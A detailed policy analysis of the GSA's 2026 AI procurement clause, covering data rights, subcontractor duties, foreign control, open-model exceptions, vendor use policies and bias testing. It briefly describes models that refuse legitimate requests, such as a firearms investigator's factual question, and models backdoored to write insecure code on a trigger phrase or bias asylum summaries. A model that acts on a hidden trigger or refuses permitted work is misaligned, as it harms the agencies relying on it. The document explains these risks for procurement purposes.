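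The issued text has two relevant provisions, and they pull in opposite directions. Technical system-level information is outside the data outputs, while government usage context describes records that need protection. The March draft suggests how GSA means them to work together. In that version, GSA listed logs and metadata among the outputs but left out token counts, provided that they contained no government data and no usage context. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which vendors usually measure and charge for an LLM's work.) If the issued text follows the same logic, a technical record is free for the vendor to use until it contains government data or becomes revealing. On that reading, four common kinds of record come out as follows:

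| Record | Usually | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Free to use | Counts by office or by hour that expose a workload |
| Error logs | Free to use | A file name, or a piece of the text that caused the error |
| Abuse flags | Protected | Merging them into totals that no longer point to the agency |
| Prompt patterns | Protected | Very little |

A monthly token count for a whole department is a billing figure. The same count split by office and hour could show, for example, that a small fraud unit had worked through three nights in a row. Figures that detailed could fall under GSA's definition, which includes the word "workloads". The vendor can avoid the problem by deleting the detailed figures once it no longer needs them for billing.

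Error logs may capture government data, mostly by accident. A line that gives only the time and an error code is system-level information. But programmers often have software copy the item that caused a failure into the log so that they can reproduce the fault. A log line with the file name "Smith_fraud_referral" contains part of what the government submitted, and it would be government data even if GSA had not mentioned usage context. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that LLM products pass data through several components. Each component may keep its own log, so government data may end up in more than one.

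Abuse flags are harder to handle because they can reveal an agency's work. Vendors run automatic checks that mark requests as related to, for example, weapons or child abuse. For most customers, a cluster of these flags suggests misuse. But an agency that investigates arms trafficking would set them off in its normal work, so its flags would roughly describe its caseload. The flags reveal most about the agencies that set them off most often. Sending flagged conversations to the vendor's staff for review would also conflict with the limits on human access, if GSA kept the "eyes off" approach. It would probably be better for the vendor to run the checks automatically and report the flags to the agency's own security staff, who know which investigations are under way, though the vendor would then rely on the customer to police itself.

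Prompt patterns are summaries of what people ask for and how they phrase it, such as that a third of an agency's requests compare two companies' invoices. They are the most useful records for improving a product and the hardest to justify calling technical, because a vendor can only produce them by analysing data inputs and the result describes the government's methods. Pooling patterns from thousands of customers might hide the agency completely, but the vendor would still have used government data to make the pool. The drafts banned commercial use of that data whether or not the result exposed anyone.

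Vendors can thus keep using most of the data they need to run the service, but they lose much of the data they would like to use to develop it. Agencies have unusual documents, and a model will improve more slowly at government work if its vendor can't learn from its failures on them. A vendor can partly make up for this by paying for test documents that imitate government files, or by asking an agency to release particular examples. Large companies can more easily afford these measures and a separate logging system for government customers. A small vendor with one product and one set of logs may have to rebuild its software before it can accept an order.

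The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised the drafts, supports the data provisions. Quinn Anex-Ries told Will that the final terms establish "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data in AI systems". The definition of data inputs is the main protection for the people described in an agency's case files, because it covers the files regardless of what they reveal about the government. Protecting usage context keeps the agency's secrets, and the agency's interests can differ from those of the people in its files. For example, a log showing that an agency runs every asylum application through a chatbot would be government usage context, but the applicants might want to know about it.

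## Subcontractors, foreign control and open models

The reseller in the example order promises that nobody will train another model on the agency's case files. But the reseller doesn't run the model and may have had no contact with the people who do, so it can keep this promise only if it can hold its suppliers to it. GSA changed its requirements for those suppliers in each version of the clause, and it retreated far from its original position on foreign suppliers.

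### The companies behind an AI product

Four kinds of company are usually involved in supplying an AI model to a government official. The developer trains the model. A host runs it on its own computers and answers requests sent over the internet. An integrator builds it into a product, such as the document assistant, by adding a search index, templates and a screen for staff. A reseller holds the contract with the government and handles prices, orders and invoices. One company can do several of these jobs. Microsoft, for example, sells its own AI software and also hosts other companies' models in its cloud.

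A reseller often has very little power over the developer. In March the law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through the Schedule. The company reaches its model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and it accepted the developer's terms by clicking a button, with no ability to negotiate them. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, prime contractors typically cannot see or control what companies further down the supply chain do. The government has no contract with those companies, so it cannot directly enforce the clause against them.

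A contractor that relies on another company's model does not control when that model is retired. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Every customer had 61 days to move, regardless of what it had promised an agency. GSA accepted this limit in the issued text. When a third party sets the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on the notice and make best efforts to give the agency access to the replacement.

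A reseller does have some leverage because it can choose a different developer, but it has much more before it signs a contract and builds a product around a particular model.

### From roles to data

In the March draft, GSA made the prime contractor responsible for every "Service Provider", meaning any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" used for the contract. Holland & Knight concluded that prime contractors would be directly liable for the compliance of commercial AI platforms and would probably have to renegotiate their agreements with them. This would be a problem for the 200-person company, whose supplier does not negotiate its agreement.

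In June GSA replaced the single category with four defined roles: LLM developer, LLM service provider, LLM system integrator and LLM system operator. These roughly correspond to training a model, offering access to it, building it into a product and running the result. Letson and colleagues read the draft as applying the duties to the entire supply chain, including companies that might have no part in the main contract.

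Under that approach, a company acquired duties because of its role, even if it never handled government data. This could work for a developer that sells access to its own model, since it has a customer agreement it can amend. It made no sense for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download. Such a developer often does not know who its users are, receives none of their data, and is unlikely to sign a subcontract with a reseller.

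The PSC called the flowdown obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. ACT asked GSA to exclude developers of open-source and open-weight models that do not host services. The Business Software Alliance doubted that service providers could comply either. Nvidia argued that the draft would shut publishers of open models out of government contracting because they could not fulfil the duties it gave them. In a comment that Will quoted, Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that people run downloaded models on, but its argument is good.

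Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers can use other companies' models, objected to answering for models it did not control. Will quoted it as writing that holding a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI was "irrational and contrary to established procurement law". Will also described Microsoft as one of the companies particularly concerned about their role in servicing third-party and open-source models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said its members could not, for example, guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content.

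Nvidia wanted GSA to remove the duties from the model's publisher, and Palantir wanted them removed from the platform. If GSA had fully agreed to both, no one would have been responsible to the agency for a model's failures. In September, GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument but gave Palantir much less of what it wanted.

The two main accounts of the issued flowdown rule describe it differently. Will reported that the duties now reach subcontractors only if they handle government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the rule in terms of tasks, with the clause binding subcontractors that design, develop or deploy an LLM that processes government data, or that take on its "operation and monitoring".

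Both accounts are right, because the data test is inside the new definition of "subcontractor". According to Wiley, a company counts as a subcontractor only if it supplies something for the contract, directly or through another supplier, and also "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The tasks then determine which of those firms must accept the clause. A company has to meet both conditions, which gives these results for an order like the document assistant:

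| Company | Handles government data? | Performs an AI task? | Must accept the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs its own model for the assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host that runs a model it has downloaded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer that only published the downloaded model | No | Yes | No |
| Firm that stores backup copies of case files | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Distributor that only forwards invoices | No | No | No |

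The third row is the change that Nvidia wanted. The fourth raises more concern because a backup firm holds the same sensitive files as the host. The backup firm still counts as a subcontractor, so the reseller has to vet it. The reseller will also need some other confidentiality agreement with the firm to keep its promises to the agency.

The words "operation and monitoring" will probably cause some arguments. A cloud company can say that its customer operates the model if it rents out bare machines, but not if it offers the model as a ready-made service. The same company may sell both kinds of product on the Schedule and run them on the same premises.

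### What the prime contractor still answers for

The reseller remains responsible for implementing the clause, but in September GSA changed how it describes the reseller's duty to check on others. According to Will, the new duty is to use "best efforts" in vetting AI subcontractors, whereas the June duty was to exercise "due diligence" over developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Wiley combines the two terms, saying the contractor must "exercise best efforts to conduct due diligence" when it selects and oversees subcontractors.

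The reseller does due diligence by reading the host's security documents, asking who owns the host and where its machines are, and following up on odd answers. "Best efforts" generally means that the reseller must try but doesn't guarantee success. American courts disagree about how much effort the phrase requires, and some treat it as little more than reasonable diligence.

It is therefore hard to say whether GSA made the duty stricter or looser, and the answer may depend on the case. The new wording helps a reseller whose supplier refuses to answer a question, provided the reseller asked, pressed for an answer and looked at other suppliers. A reseller that sent one questionnaire and filed the reply is worse off, since it could have done more. The word "overseeing" also means that the reseller must keep checking after signing. If a foreign investor buys the host in the second year, the reseller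 should not rely on the first year's questionnaire.

According to Wiley, the reseller demonstrates compliance through flowdowns, subcontractor attestations and documented due diligence. A flowdown is a promise, while an attestation is a signed statement that something is true, such as that the host does not use customers' files for training. GSA had already allowed attestations in June, when contractors could rely on either attestations or flowdowns, according to Venable. Contractors also had to report known non-adherence.

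Attestations matter because a large developer may refuse to sign a reseller's subcontract but agree to publish one statement for all its government customers. A single statement is less work for everyone, but it is weaker than a subcontract because the developer writes it and chooses what to leave out. A reseller would have to compare the statement with the clause line by line and find other evidence for whatever is missing. The contracting officer would be wise to ask for that comparison.

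The prime contractor has further duties that it can't delegate to a supplier. It must tell the contracting officer about a material violation. Where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the LLM, it must also give the agency the guidance, documentation and technical means to set it up compliantly. For example, if the assistant keeps files separate only when an administrator turns on a setting, the reseller must explain that setting to the agency.

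Baker Botts considered the False Claims Act a larger danger for prime contractors. Under the act, companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment can owe the government three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf, and they filed 1,297 cases in fiscal year 2025. Baker Botts warned that each invoice sent while an upstream provider was in breach could count as a separate false claim. A whistleblower would sue the prime contractor, even though another company controls the technology.

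That warning was about the March draft, and it seems too strong for the issued text. A reseller that had to vouch for a developer's conduct would have been certifying something it could not know. Now it certifies its own best efforts, which it can document. The statute also requires that the falsehood be material to the government's decision to pay. Baker Botts relied on an OMB memorandum that called compliance material, but that memorandum is about ideological bias in AI, so it is poor evidence that a supplier's nationality, for example, is material. The firm also cites a 2018 case, *Folliard v. Comstor*, in which the court found that breaches of a country-of-origin law were not material because the government had kept buying despite knowing of them. A reseller that never looked into its host would have a much weaker defence.

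### Foreign control in the three versions

In its March draft, GSA required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". Jenner & Block, which quoted this prohibition, warned that it applied to foreign open-source model components.

Hardly any product could have met that standard. Baker Botts described a typical system from an American developer, with training data labelled in Kenya, open-source components from research labs around the world, chips designed in California and made in Taiwan, and servers in Virginia. GSA had not explained which of these facts determined whether the system was "developed and produced" in America, and if all of them counted, the government could not have bought any AI.

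The June version sets a softer duty to "maximize" the use of LLMs from companies incorporated in the United States. Letson and colleagues found that it also includes criteria for foreign control, a reference to the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries (which includes China and Russia), and an allowance for incidental foreign components. The PSC welcomed the move to risk-based screening. ACT wanted GSA to judge foreign components by the risk they posed, and the Business Software Alliance asked it to drop the limits on foreign open-source components.

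A company's place of incorporation is a poor guide to who made a model, though it is easy to look up. A start-up incorporated in Delaware can download a model that got nearly all its training in Beijing, train it a little further on English business letters and sell it under its own name. A model made in the US can also be mistaken for a foreign one, because a developer whose staff and machines are all in Texas can have a foreign parent company.

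GSA kept foreign-control requirements in the issued text. Wiley describes them as requirements on the "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control" of a model or component. In ordinary usage, origin is where and by whom a model was made, and ownership is who holds the rights or the shares. Jurisdiction is whose courts and officials can give a company orders, and control is who can actually direct it, for instance through a board seat or a large loan. The Delaware start-up looks American by ownership but foreign by origin, so a vendor needs to check each of the four separately. It should take the precise tests from the clause in its own contract, not the June draft, because GSA rewrote so much in between.

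A Schedule contractor whose product is allowed under the AI clause can still lose it under a second clause, 552.540-71, which covers supply-chain risk in products and services generally. GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) lists foreign ownership, control or influence among the risks. GSA may notify a contractor of a risk before or after it awards the contract, and may remove the product temporarily while it investigates. If the contractor cannot reduce the risk, the contracting officer can remove the product permanently, decline to extend the contract, or terminate it. GSA's *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 33* gives September 2026 as the planned date for adding the clause to Schedule contracts.

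### Fully open, open-weight and open-LLM

People in the industry use "open" loosely, often for any model they can download. GSA defined three terms in September, and the differences between them determine who gets an exception from the foreign-control flowdown.

| Term | What is public | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, parameters, code for training, testing and data processing, and the datasets | Yes |
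| Open-weight model | Parameters, but not the corresponding training code and data | No |
| Open-LLM component | The source code of one part of an LLM system, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it | Yes |

Anyone who has a model's parameters, also called weights, can run it on a powerful enough computer, but the parameters do not show how the model was made. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, are also published with their training data and code. An open-LLM component is usually ordinary software, such as the program that loads a model onto a set of chips and divides incoming requests among them.

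Under the exception, a prime contractor does not have to include the parts of the clause about origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control in its subcontracts when they concern a fully open model or an open-LLM component. It must still pass down the rest of the clause, including the duties on government data, to any subcontractor that meets the two conditions for flowdown. Wiley describes the foreign-control parts as "not required flowdowns", so the exception seems to release only the subcontractor and leave the prime contractor's duties under its own contract in place.

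The exception mostly helps hosts and integrators. The developer of a downloaded model does not need it, because the developer handles no government data and is not a subcontractor. The host is a subcontractor, and without the exception it would have to accept terms about the nationality of everything it runs. If its request-handling software had 400 volunteer contributors in thirty countries, some known only by a username, the host could not honestly sign a statement about who controls that software, and the issued text does not require it to.

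The definitions suggest that GSA left out open-weight models because outsiders cannot inspect their training data and code. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then, for example, to write code with a security hole. Researchers cannot reliably find this behavior by examining the parameters. If they have the training data and code, they can at least search for the examples that taught it, or repeat part of the training and compare the results. Otherwise, the developer's identity is one of the few clues a buyer has, which is a reason to keep asking about it.

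The distinction is defensible, though I would not rely much on the inspection. A modern model's training data can run to trillions of words, and nobody will read it all. A dishonest developer could also publish a clean dataset and train on another, and repeating the whole training to detect this would be very expensive.

An open-weight developer might argue that its model qualifies as an open-LLM component if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, as many do. The argument probably fails, because GSA requires a component to be available "in source code form" and trained weights are not source code. It would also make little sense to define open-weight models separately and then exempt them all as open-LLM components. Will also reported that models with only their weights published do not get the exception.

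The exception will therefore help software components far more often than models. Companies rarely publish their training data, partly because it is valuable and partly because some of it may belong to other people. Few vendors sell models that qualify for the exception, and many would like to sell models that it does not cover.

### How far Nvidia's argument goes

The usual worry about foreign AI is that data will go abroad. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so an agency that sends case files to a model on a Chinese company's servers has to assume that the Chinese government can get them. That risk is a strong reason to restrict foreign hosts, but it does not apply to a Chinese model downloaded and run on a server in Virginia, which sends nothing back to its developer unless someone sets it up to.

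Nvidia's principle fits this concern well. If the concern is who sees the files, the duties should fall on whoever holds the files, and the nationality of a model's author who never sees them is irrelevant.

But a model can also do harm without leaking anything. A hidden instruction of the kind described above works just as well on an American server, and so does a subtler bias. An assistant that summarises asylum claims, for example, could consistently play down one government's abuses, and officials who read only the summaries would have no reason to notice. GSA had this sort of risk in mind in June, when it asked commenters about changes in foreign ownership that might covertly affect government data *or decisions*. It matters here who made the model, because the maker could have planted the instruction or bias. Nvidia's argument is right about confidentiality but doesn't address the integrity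 of the model's output.

There are replies to the integrity argument. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Meta, Google, OpenAI and more than 200 other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Will reported that the signatories called closed models "not inherently safe", since they can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argued that open models protect customers from lock-in. Unlike the agency with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 61 days, an agency with a downloaded model can test it for as long as it likes, freeze the version that passed, and keep running it after the developer stops supporting it.

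These are good reasons for agencies to use open-weight models, but not particularly good reasons to ignore where a model comes from. The letter's case is for openness in general, and an agency can get nearly all of those benefits from an open model whose developer it has some reason to trust. Testing also helps, but testers can miss a behaviour triggered only by a phrase they did not think of.

The clause may also be one of the few federal checks on open models. White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for potential security risks, although this could change, according to a New York Times report that Will cited.

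GSA now decides which suppliers must accept the clause largely by who handles the data, but it still bases the foreign-control requirements on who made and controls the model. I think this is about right in principle. Its main weakness is that it disadvantages agencies that want the best model they can run themselves.

That drawback matters in December 2026 because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, among them Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot. Agencies have alternatives. Amazon offers an American open-weight model, Ergo, and the French company Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models. Although France is an ally, a French model is still foreign, so a vendor would have to check it against each requirement.

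An agency that avoids the Chinese models may lose little if it needs a document assistant, but it may notice the difference if it wants a model to repair old software.

### The same order with an American and a Chinese model

Suppose the hosting company in the $4 million order downloads Ergo and runs it on its own machines in Virginia. Amazon developed the model but receives no case files and has no part in the order, so it is not a subcontractor and the reseller does not need its signature. The June draft would have covered Amazon just for developing the model.

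The host handles every file and operates the model, so it must accept the clause, including the foreign-control requirements, because Ergo is an open-weight model and gets no exception. The host should be able to meet these requirements easily. It can attest that it runs an unmodified copy of a model from an American company, and record the download date and the file's digital fingerprint so that anyone can later confirm it is the same file. The reseller adds this to its own notes on who owns the host and where the machines are.

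If Amazon's own cloud business hosts Ergo and offers it as a ready-made service, Amazon is handling the agency's files and operating the model. That makes it a subcontractor, even though developing the model alone would not.

Neither arrangement lets the reseller see how Amazon trained Ergo. If the model has a serious flaw, the host can stop using it, but no one involved in the order can make Amazon fix it. The reseller is still responsible to the agency for the assistant.

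If the host downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, the machines are the same, the case files stay in Virginia, and Moonshot never sees them. Moonshot is not a subcontractor either. Every duty about government data works the same way as it did with Ergo, and the agency's files are no more likely to reach Moonshot in Beijing than they were to reach Amazon in Seattle.

The difference lies in what the host and the reseller can truthfully say about the model. Its developer is Chinese, and diligence can't change that, so an attestation would only record the problem. The March wording would have prohibited the model outright. Under the June wording, the reseller would have had to explain why it chose a model from a country on the adversary list when American ones were available, and it could not plausibly call the model "incidental" when the model does all the work.

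Under the issued text, the reseller would have to meet the clause's requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control before offering the assistant. It is most likely to fail with a Chinese open-weight model. A careful reseller would get a written answer from the contracting officer before shipping such a product. Even then, GSA could remove the product from the Schedule under its separate supply-chain clause.

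If Moonshot also published its training code and all its datasets, Kimi could become a fully open model. The host would then no longer have to accept the foreign-control terms for it, even though the agency would be buying the same Chinese model. The reseller would apparently still be bound by those terms.

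## Whether a vendor's own terms can limit government use

The developer of the model behind the document assistant restricts how customers may use it. Suppose its rules forbid predicting who will commit fraud, and a manager at the agency wants the assistant to rank 9,000 benefit claimants by how likely they are to do so. The ranking may be lawful, but the agency still needs to know whether the developer's rule binds it. The March draft and the issued clause differ on this.

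### Use policies and trained-in refusals

One way AI companies restrict the use of their models is through an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses and forms part of the customer's agreement. Companies enforce the policy from outside the model by using filters to check prompts and answers, having staff review suspicious accounts, and suspending customers who break the rules.

A developer trains a model to refuse certain requests by showing it requests it should decline, or by rewarding it for declining them, until it declines similar requests without a separate filter. This behavior is spread through the model's parameters, so there is no list of refusals that an engineer could edit for one customer.

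A company can agree in writing to waive its policy for a customer, and it can take account of who the customer is. But it often cannot detect a breach. If an agency looks up ten thousand people one at a time, each request looks ordinary. The model, by contrast, usually has only the text of a conversation to go on, so it may not be able to tell who the customer is. It may refuse to tell an arms-trafficking investigator how criminals convert blank-firing pistols, although the developer never meant to hinder the police.

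### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over the company's use policy for its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Its officials said they had no interest in either use, and that the law rather than a supplier sets the limits on military operations. Anthropic answered that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do with data the government may legally buy.

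After the Pentagon's ultimatum, federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic went to court. In *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) wrote on 19 June that neither side had won definitively and that the federal appeals court in Washington was expediting its review of the question.

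By autumn, GSA was offering Anthropic's models to agencies. Wilkinson (2026) reported the expanded agreement on 27 October in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The agreement does not settle the dispute with the Pentagon, which can buy AI without GSA.

### The March draft's licence and its bar on refusals

GSA released the March draft about a week after the order against Anthropic. Venable thought GSA was following the Pentagon's lead, because the draft required the kind of permission Anthropic had refused to give. The timing is consistent with that view, although the label "(FEB 2026)" on the text suggests GSA may have written some of it before the dispute peaked.

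The draft required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence "for any lawful Government purpose", as quoted in Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Under a second provision, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or a service provider.

The word "irrevocable" mattered almost as much as "any lawful". A software company's main sanction against a customer who breaks its rules is to withdraw the licence, and the draft would have removed that sanction even if some of the company's rules had still applied.

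The draft clause would have left few of a vendor's own usage rules in force. Its order of precedence, which sets which document applies when two conflict, put the clause above the vendor's commercial terms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that limits on lawful government use in a vendor's standard terms "would likely be ineffective". According to Crowell & Moring, the clause would even have overridden terms of sale that the government had already accepted.

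This was a change for companies on the Schedule. Sheppard Mullin noted that for about a decade GSA had tried to match commercial software terms where the law allowed. Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* that under that approach the government typically acquires only the intellectual property rights that the commercial licence customarily provides.

#### Who should decide

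The argument for the March provisions starts from accountability. Voters can remove a government, and Congress and the courts can stop an agency that goes too far, but nobody elects the people who write a vendor's use policy. The vendor can also change that policy after an agency has built a service on its model. And if each vendor's policy binds the government, what an office can do for the public depends partly on which vendor won the contract. Ramsden and Loring say the government aims to receive the full product it has bought, whatever commercial or political risk the vendor sees in a request.

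That is a good reason not to give a supplier a veto over public policy, but it does less to justify imposing one licence on every vendor in a catalogue. An agency that dislikes one company's restrictions can usually buy from another, and it can require the uses it needs in its order. The March draft would have required a vendor of letter-drafting software to permit every lawful use that any agency might later think of. "Lawful" is also a loose limit for a new technology, because legislators have not yet considered many of the things it makes easy.

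Civil-liberties groups also objected on political grounds. In April, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) told GSA that the draft came amid wider efforts to "weaponize the federal procurement process" to influence what AI companies develop. Companies that want federal business may build one product for everyone, so a condition in a government contract could affect private customers too.

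#### What a contract can change in a model

The ban on refusals was harder to comply with in practice than the licence. A vendor can comply with the licence by not enforcing its own policy, but a model that has learned to decline a request will keep declining it whatever the vendor has signed. Ward & Berry complained that the draft did not define "discretionary policies", and that developers cannot easily separate or disable safety mechanisms they build during training.

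GSA seems to have foreseen part of this. Subject to Inquiry reported that the draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. On a generous reading, the ban on refusals therefore covered only filters, account rules and the standing instructions a vendor gives its model. But the draft still prohibited refusals based on company policy, and a refusal learned in training usually stems from company policy. Ramsden and Loring could not see how a contractor would comply without making the changes that the draft said were unnecessary.

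Removing refusals can also make a model less reliable. Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the same stage of training that teaches it to admit uncertainty and avoid inventing answers. If an engineer simply makes the model stop refusing, it may also become more likely to answer without a sound basis. An agency would then get its fraud ranking, with confident reasons for each claimant, when the model should have replied that the files did not support one.

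The technical objection has limits, because people who have a model's parameters can remove much of its tendency to refuse, and altered copies of open-weight models circulate on the internet. Some refusals are also mistakes, which developers try to reduce for all their customers. A narrower rule requiring vendors to work on refusals that obstruct an agency's ordinary tasks would have been workable. GSA's version instead made the prime contractor responsible for refusals, and a prime contractor that is only a reseller has no access to the model's parameters.

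### What GSA withdrew in June

The June draft dropped both provisions, according to Jenner & Block. Its new licence covered the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. An agency therefore could not have used this licence to demand a version of a model that refuses less, unless the developer already sold one.

Two days after the June draft came out, Ramsden and Loring reported that it still contained the bar on refusals. They were probably working from the March wording, because they place the bar in paragraph (b), which covers background data in the June draft, according to Jenner & Block. That firm also gives the paragraph number of the narrower licence that replaced the bar. Crowell & Moring likewise described the June draft as a retreat from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence.

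The licence was still irrevocable after this retreat, and the Business Software Alliance asked GSA to delete the word "irrevocable" as contrary to standard contracting practice. It also argued, citing a federal statute (41 U.S.C. 3307), that GSA should start from a vendor's commercial terms and add only clauses that the law requires or that are normal in commerce.

The June draft gave vendors a better standard licence but less freedom to negotiate changes to it. The March draft had let the agency and the vendor agree to revise key paragraphs for a particular order. Under the June draft, Jenner & Block found, any adjustment needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

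Neither March provision appears in Will's account of the issued terms. Critics of the drafts who welcomed the September text would very likely have noticed if the provisions had returned.

### The order of precedence in the issued clause

GSA kept an order-of-precedence provision. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause, where it applies, prevails over any conflicting contractor policies or commercial terms, including "click-wrap" and "browse-wrap" agreements. A customer accepts a click-wrap agreement by pressing a button, while under a browse-wrap agreement a website's owner treats anyone who uses the site as having agreed.

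A rule that the contract takes precedence over the vendor's terms is useful even to people who disliked the March draft. An employee who opens a new AI tool and clicks "I accept" has no authority to give up the government's rights, and may not have read the terms. Without an order of precedence, a vendor could promise in the contract to protect an agency's files and then withdraw that promise in its terms of service.

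Wiley notes that the rule also has an exception for some things the clause will not replace. Vendors should read the exception in their own contracts before they rely on a use policy. If it preserves commercial terms that do not conflict with the clause, it confirms the reading set out below. If it instead preserves other government requirements, such as security rules, that reading depends only on the word "conflicting".

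### When a ban on a use conflicts with the clause

Two contract terms conflict when a party cannot obey both, or when one takes away something the other grants. A vendor's policy therefore loses its force only if it contradicts something in the clause.

| Vendor's term or practice | What the clause provides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company may study customers' files for its own research | Access to government data only as far as the contract requires | The clause prevails |
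| Customers may not test the model for weaknesses | The government may run automated assessments | The clause prevails |
| Customers may not use the model to predict fraud | Nothing, unless the licence covers this use | The ban survives |
| The model declines a factual question about weapons | The contractor must use reasonable efforts to have it respond factually | Open to dispute |

The March draft and the issued clause differ most on the third row, claimant ranking. The March draft would have given the agency a licence for any lawful purpose, which would have overridden the developer's ban on ranking claimants. The issued clause mainly covers data protection. An agency can follow all of its data rules without ranking claimants, so the clause does not conflict with the ban, and the ban still applies.

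The licence is the part most likely to change this result. If GSA kept the June wording, the answer depends on what the agency ordered. The licence for an order of summaries and draft replies does not cover fraud prediction. If the agency had written "rank claimants by risk of fraud" into the order, the licence would cover that use, and the clause would override the developer's ban because the ban would take away a right the licence grants. Under that wording, an agency could still overcome a vendor's ban, but it would have to name the use in advance, and the vendor could decline the order.

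An agency could argue for a broader reading. "Contractor policies" come first in the clause's list of what it overrides, and a use policy is the best-known policy an AI company has. The agency might add that a right to use the product is pointless if the vendor can forbid any use it likes. But the list covers only conflicting policies, and GSA removed language that plainly overrode use bans. Contractors must also tell the government when a material change decreases the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", Will reported. GSA would have little reason to require that warning if it thought the clause already overrode such restrictions.

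American courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which here is the government. A vendor cannot count on this, because a contractor that sees an obvious ambiguity before signing is generally expected to ask about it, and no large AI company could now claim that it had never thought about use restrictions. The safest course is for the vendor to ask the contracting officer and move the ban from its website into the order itself, so that the government knowingly accepts it as a term.

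The fourth row is harder because a model that declines to explain how a converted pistol works has arguably failed to answer a factual prompt. The agency could say that the duty to respond factually overrides the policy behind the refusal. Will reported that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw "a little bit of room" in that duty for an official to try to "force the hand of a vendor". The vendor would answer that it owes reasonable efforts, and that nobody can train a model never to refuse a proper question. In June, Jenner & Block advised contractors to keep a record of government-relevant requests that their models declined. Such a record is still worth keeping because it can show whether a refusal was a rare mistake or a rule.

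### Developers outside the contract

The order of precedence binds only companies that have accepted the clause. That includes a developer that runs the model for the document assistant, but not one that only published the model for download. Some downloadable models come with licences that forbid certain uses, and a contract between an agency and a reseller cannot cancel the rights of a company that never signed it.

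A reseller can therefore make two promises that it cannot both keep. Suppose it accepts an order that includes the fraud ranking and uses a downloaded model whose licence forbids that use. The clause prevails between the reseller and the agency, so the reseller must deliver the ranking, but doing so breaks the developer's licence and the reseller may lose the right to use the model. The reseller has to check for this conflict before it signs by comparing the tasks in the order with the developer's list of forbidden uses.

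Even if a vendor's ban survives, enforcing it is awkward. Federal contracts normally require a contractor to keep performing while a dispute with the agency is pending. A company that would cut off a private customer immediately may have to keep the assistant running for the agency while it disputes the claimant ranking through a formal claim. A refusal trained into the model avoids this delay because it takes effect when the manager types the request.

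## Factual answers, bias and government testing

The duty to answer factually, which an official might try to use against a model's refusals, comes from Executive Order 14319. President Trump signed the order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". GSA wrote the principles into its drafts but removed most of that language in September. It kept a right to test vendors' LLMs for bias, with few limits on how.

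### The executive order and its two principles

The order opens with examples of AI products that, in the administration's view, put ideology ahead of accuracy. The best known is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope. The order does not name the product, but in February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after similar complaints.

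The first principle is truth-seeking. When a user asks for facts or analysis, an LLM must be truthful, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a speech in favour of a wealth tax if an official asks for one.

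A tester can check truthfulness by comparing answers with known facts. Neutrality is harder to check, partly because the ban on encoding judgments depends on what the developer intended. A model can lean to one side because of its training text, even if nobody intended it to, and a tester cannot tell from its answers alone whether the lean was deliberate.

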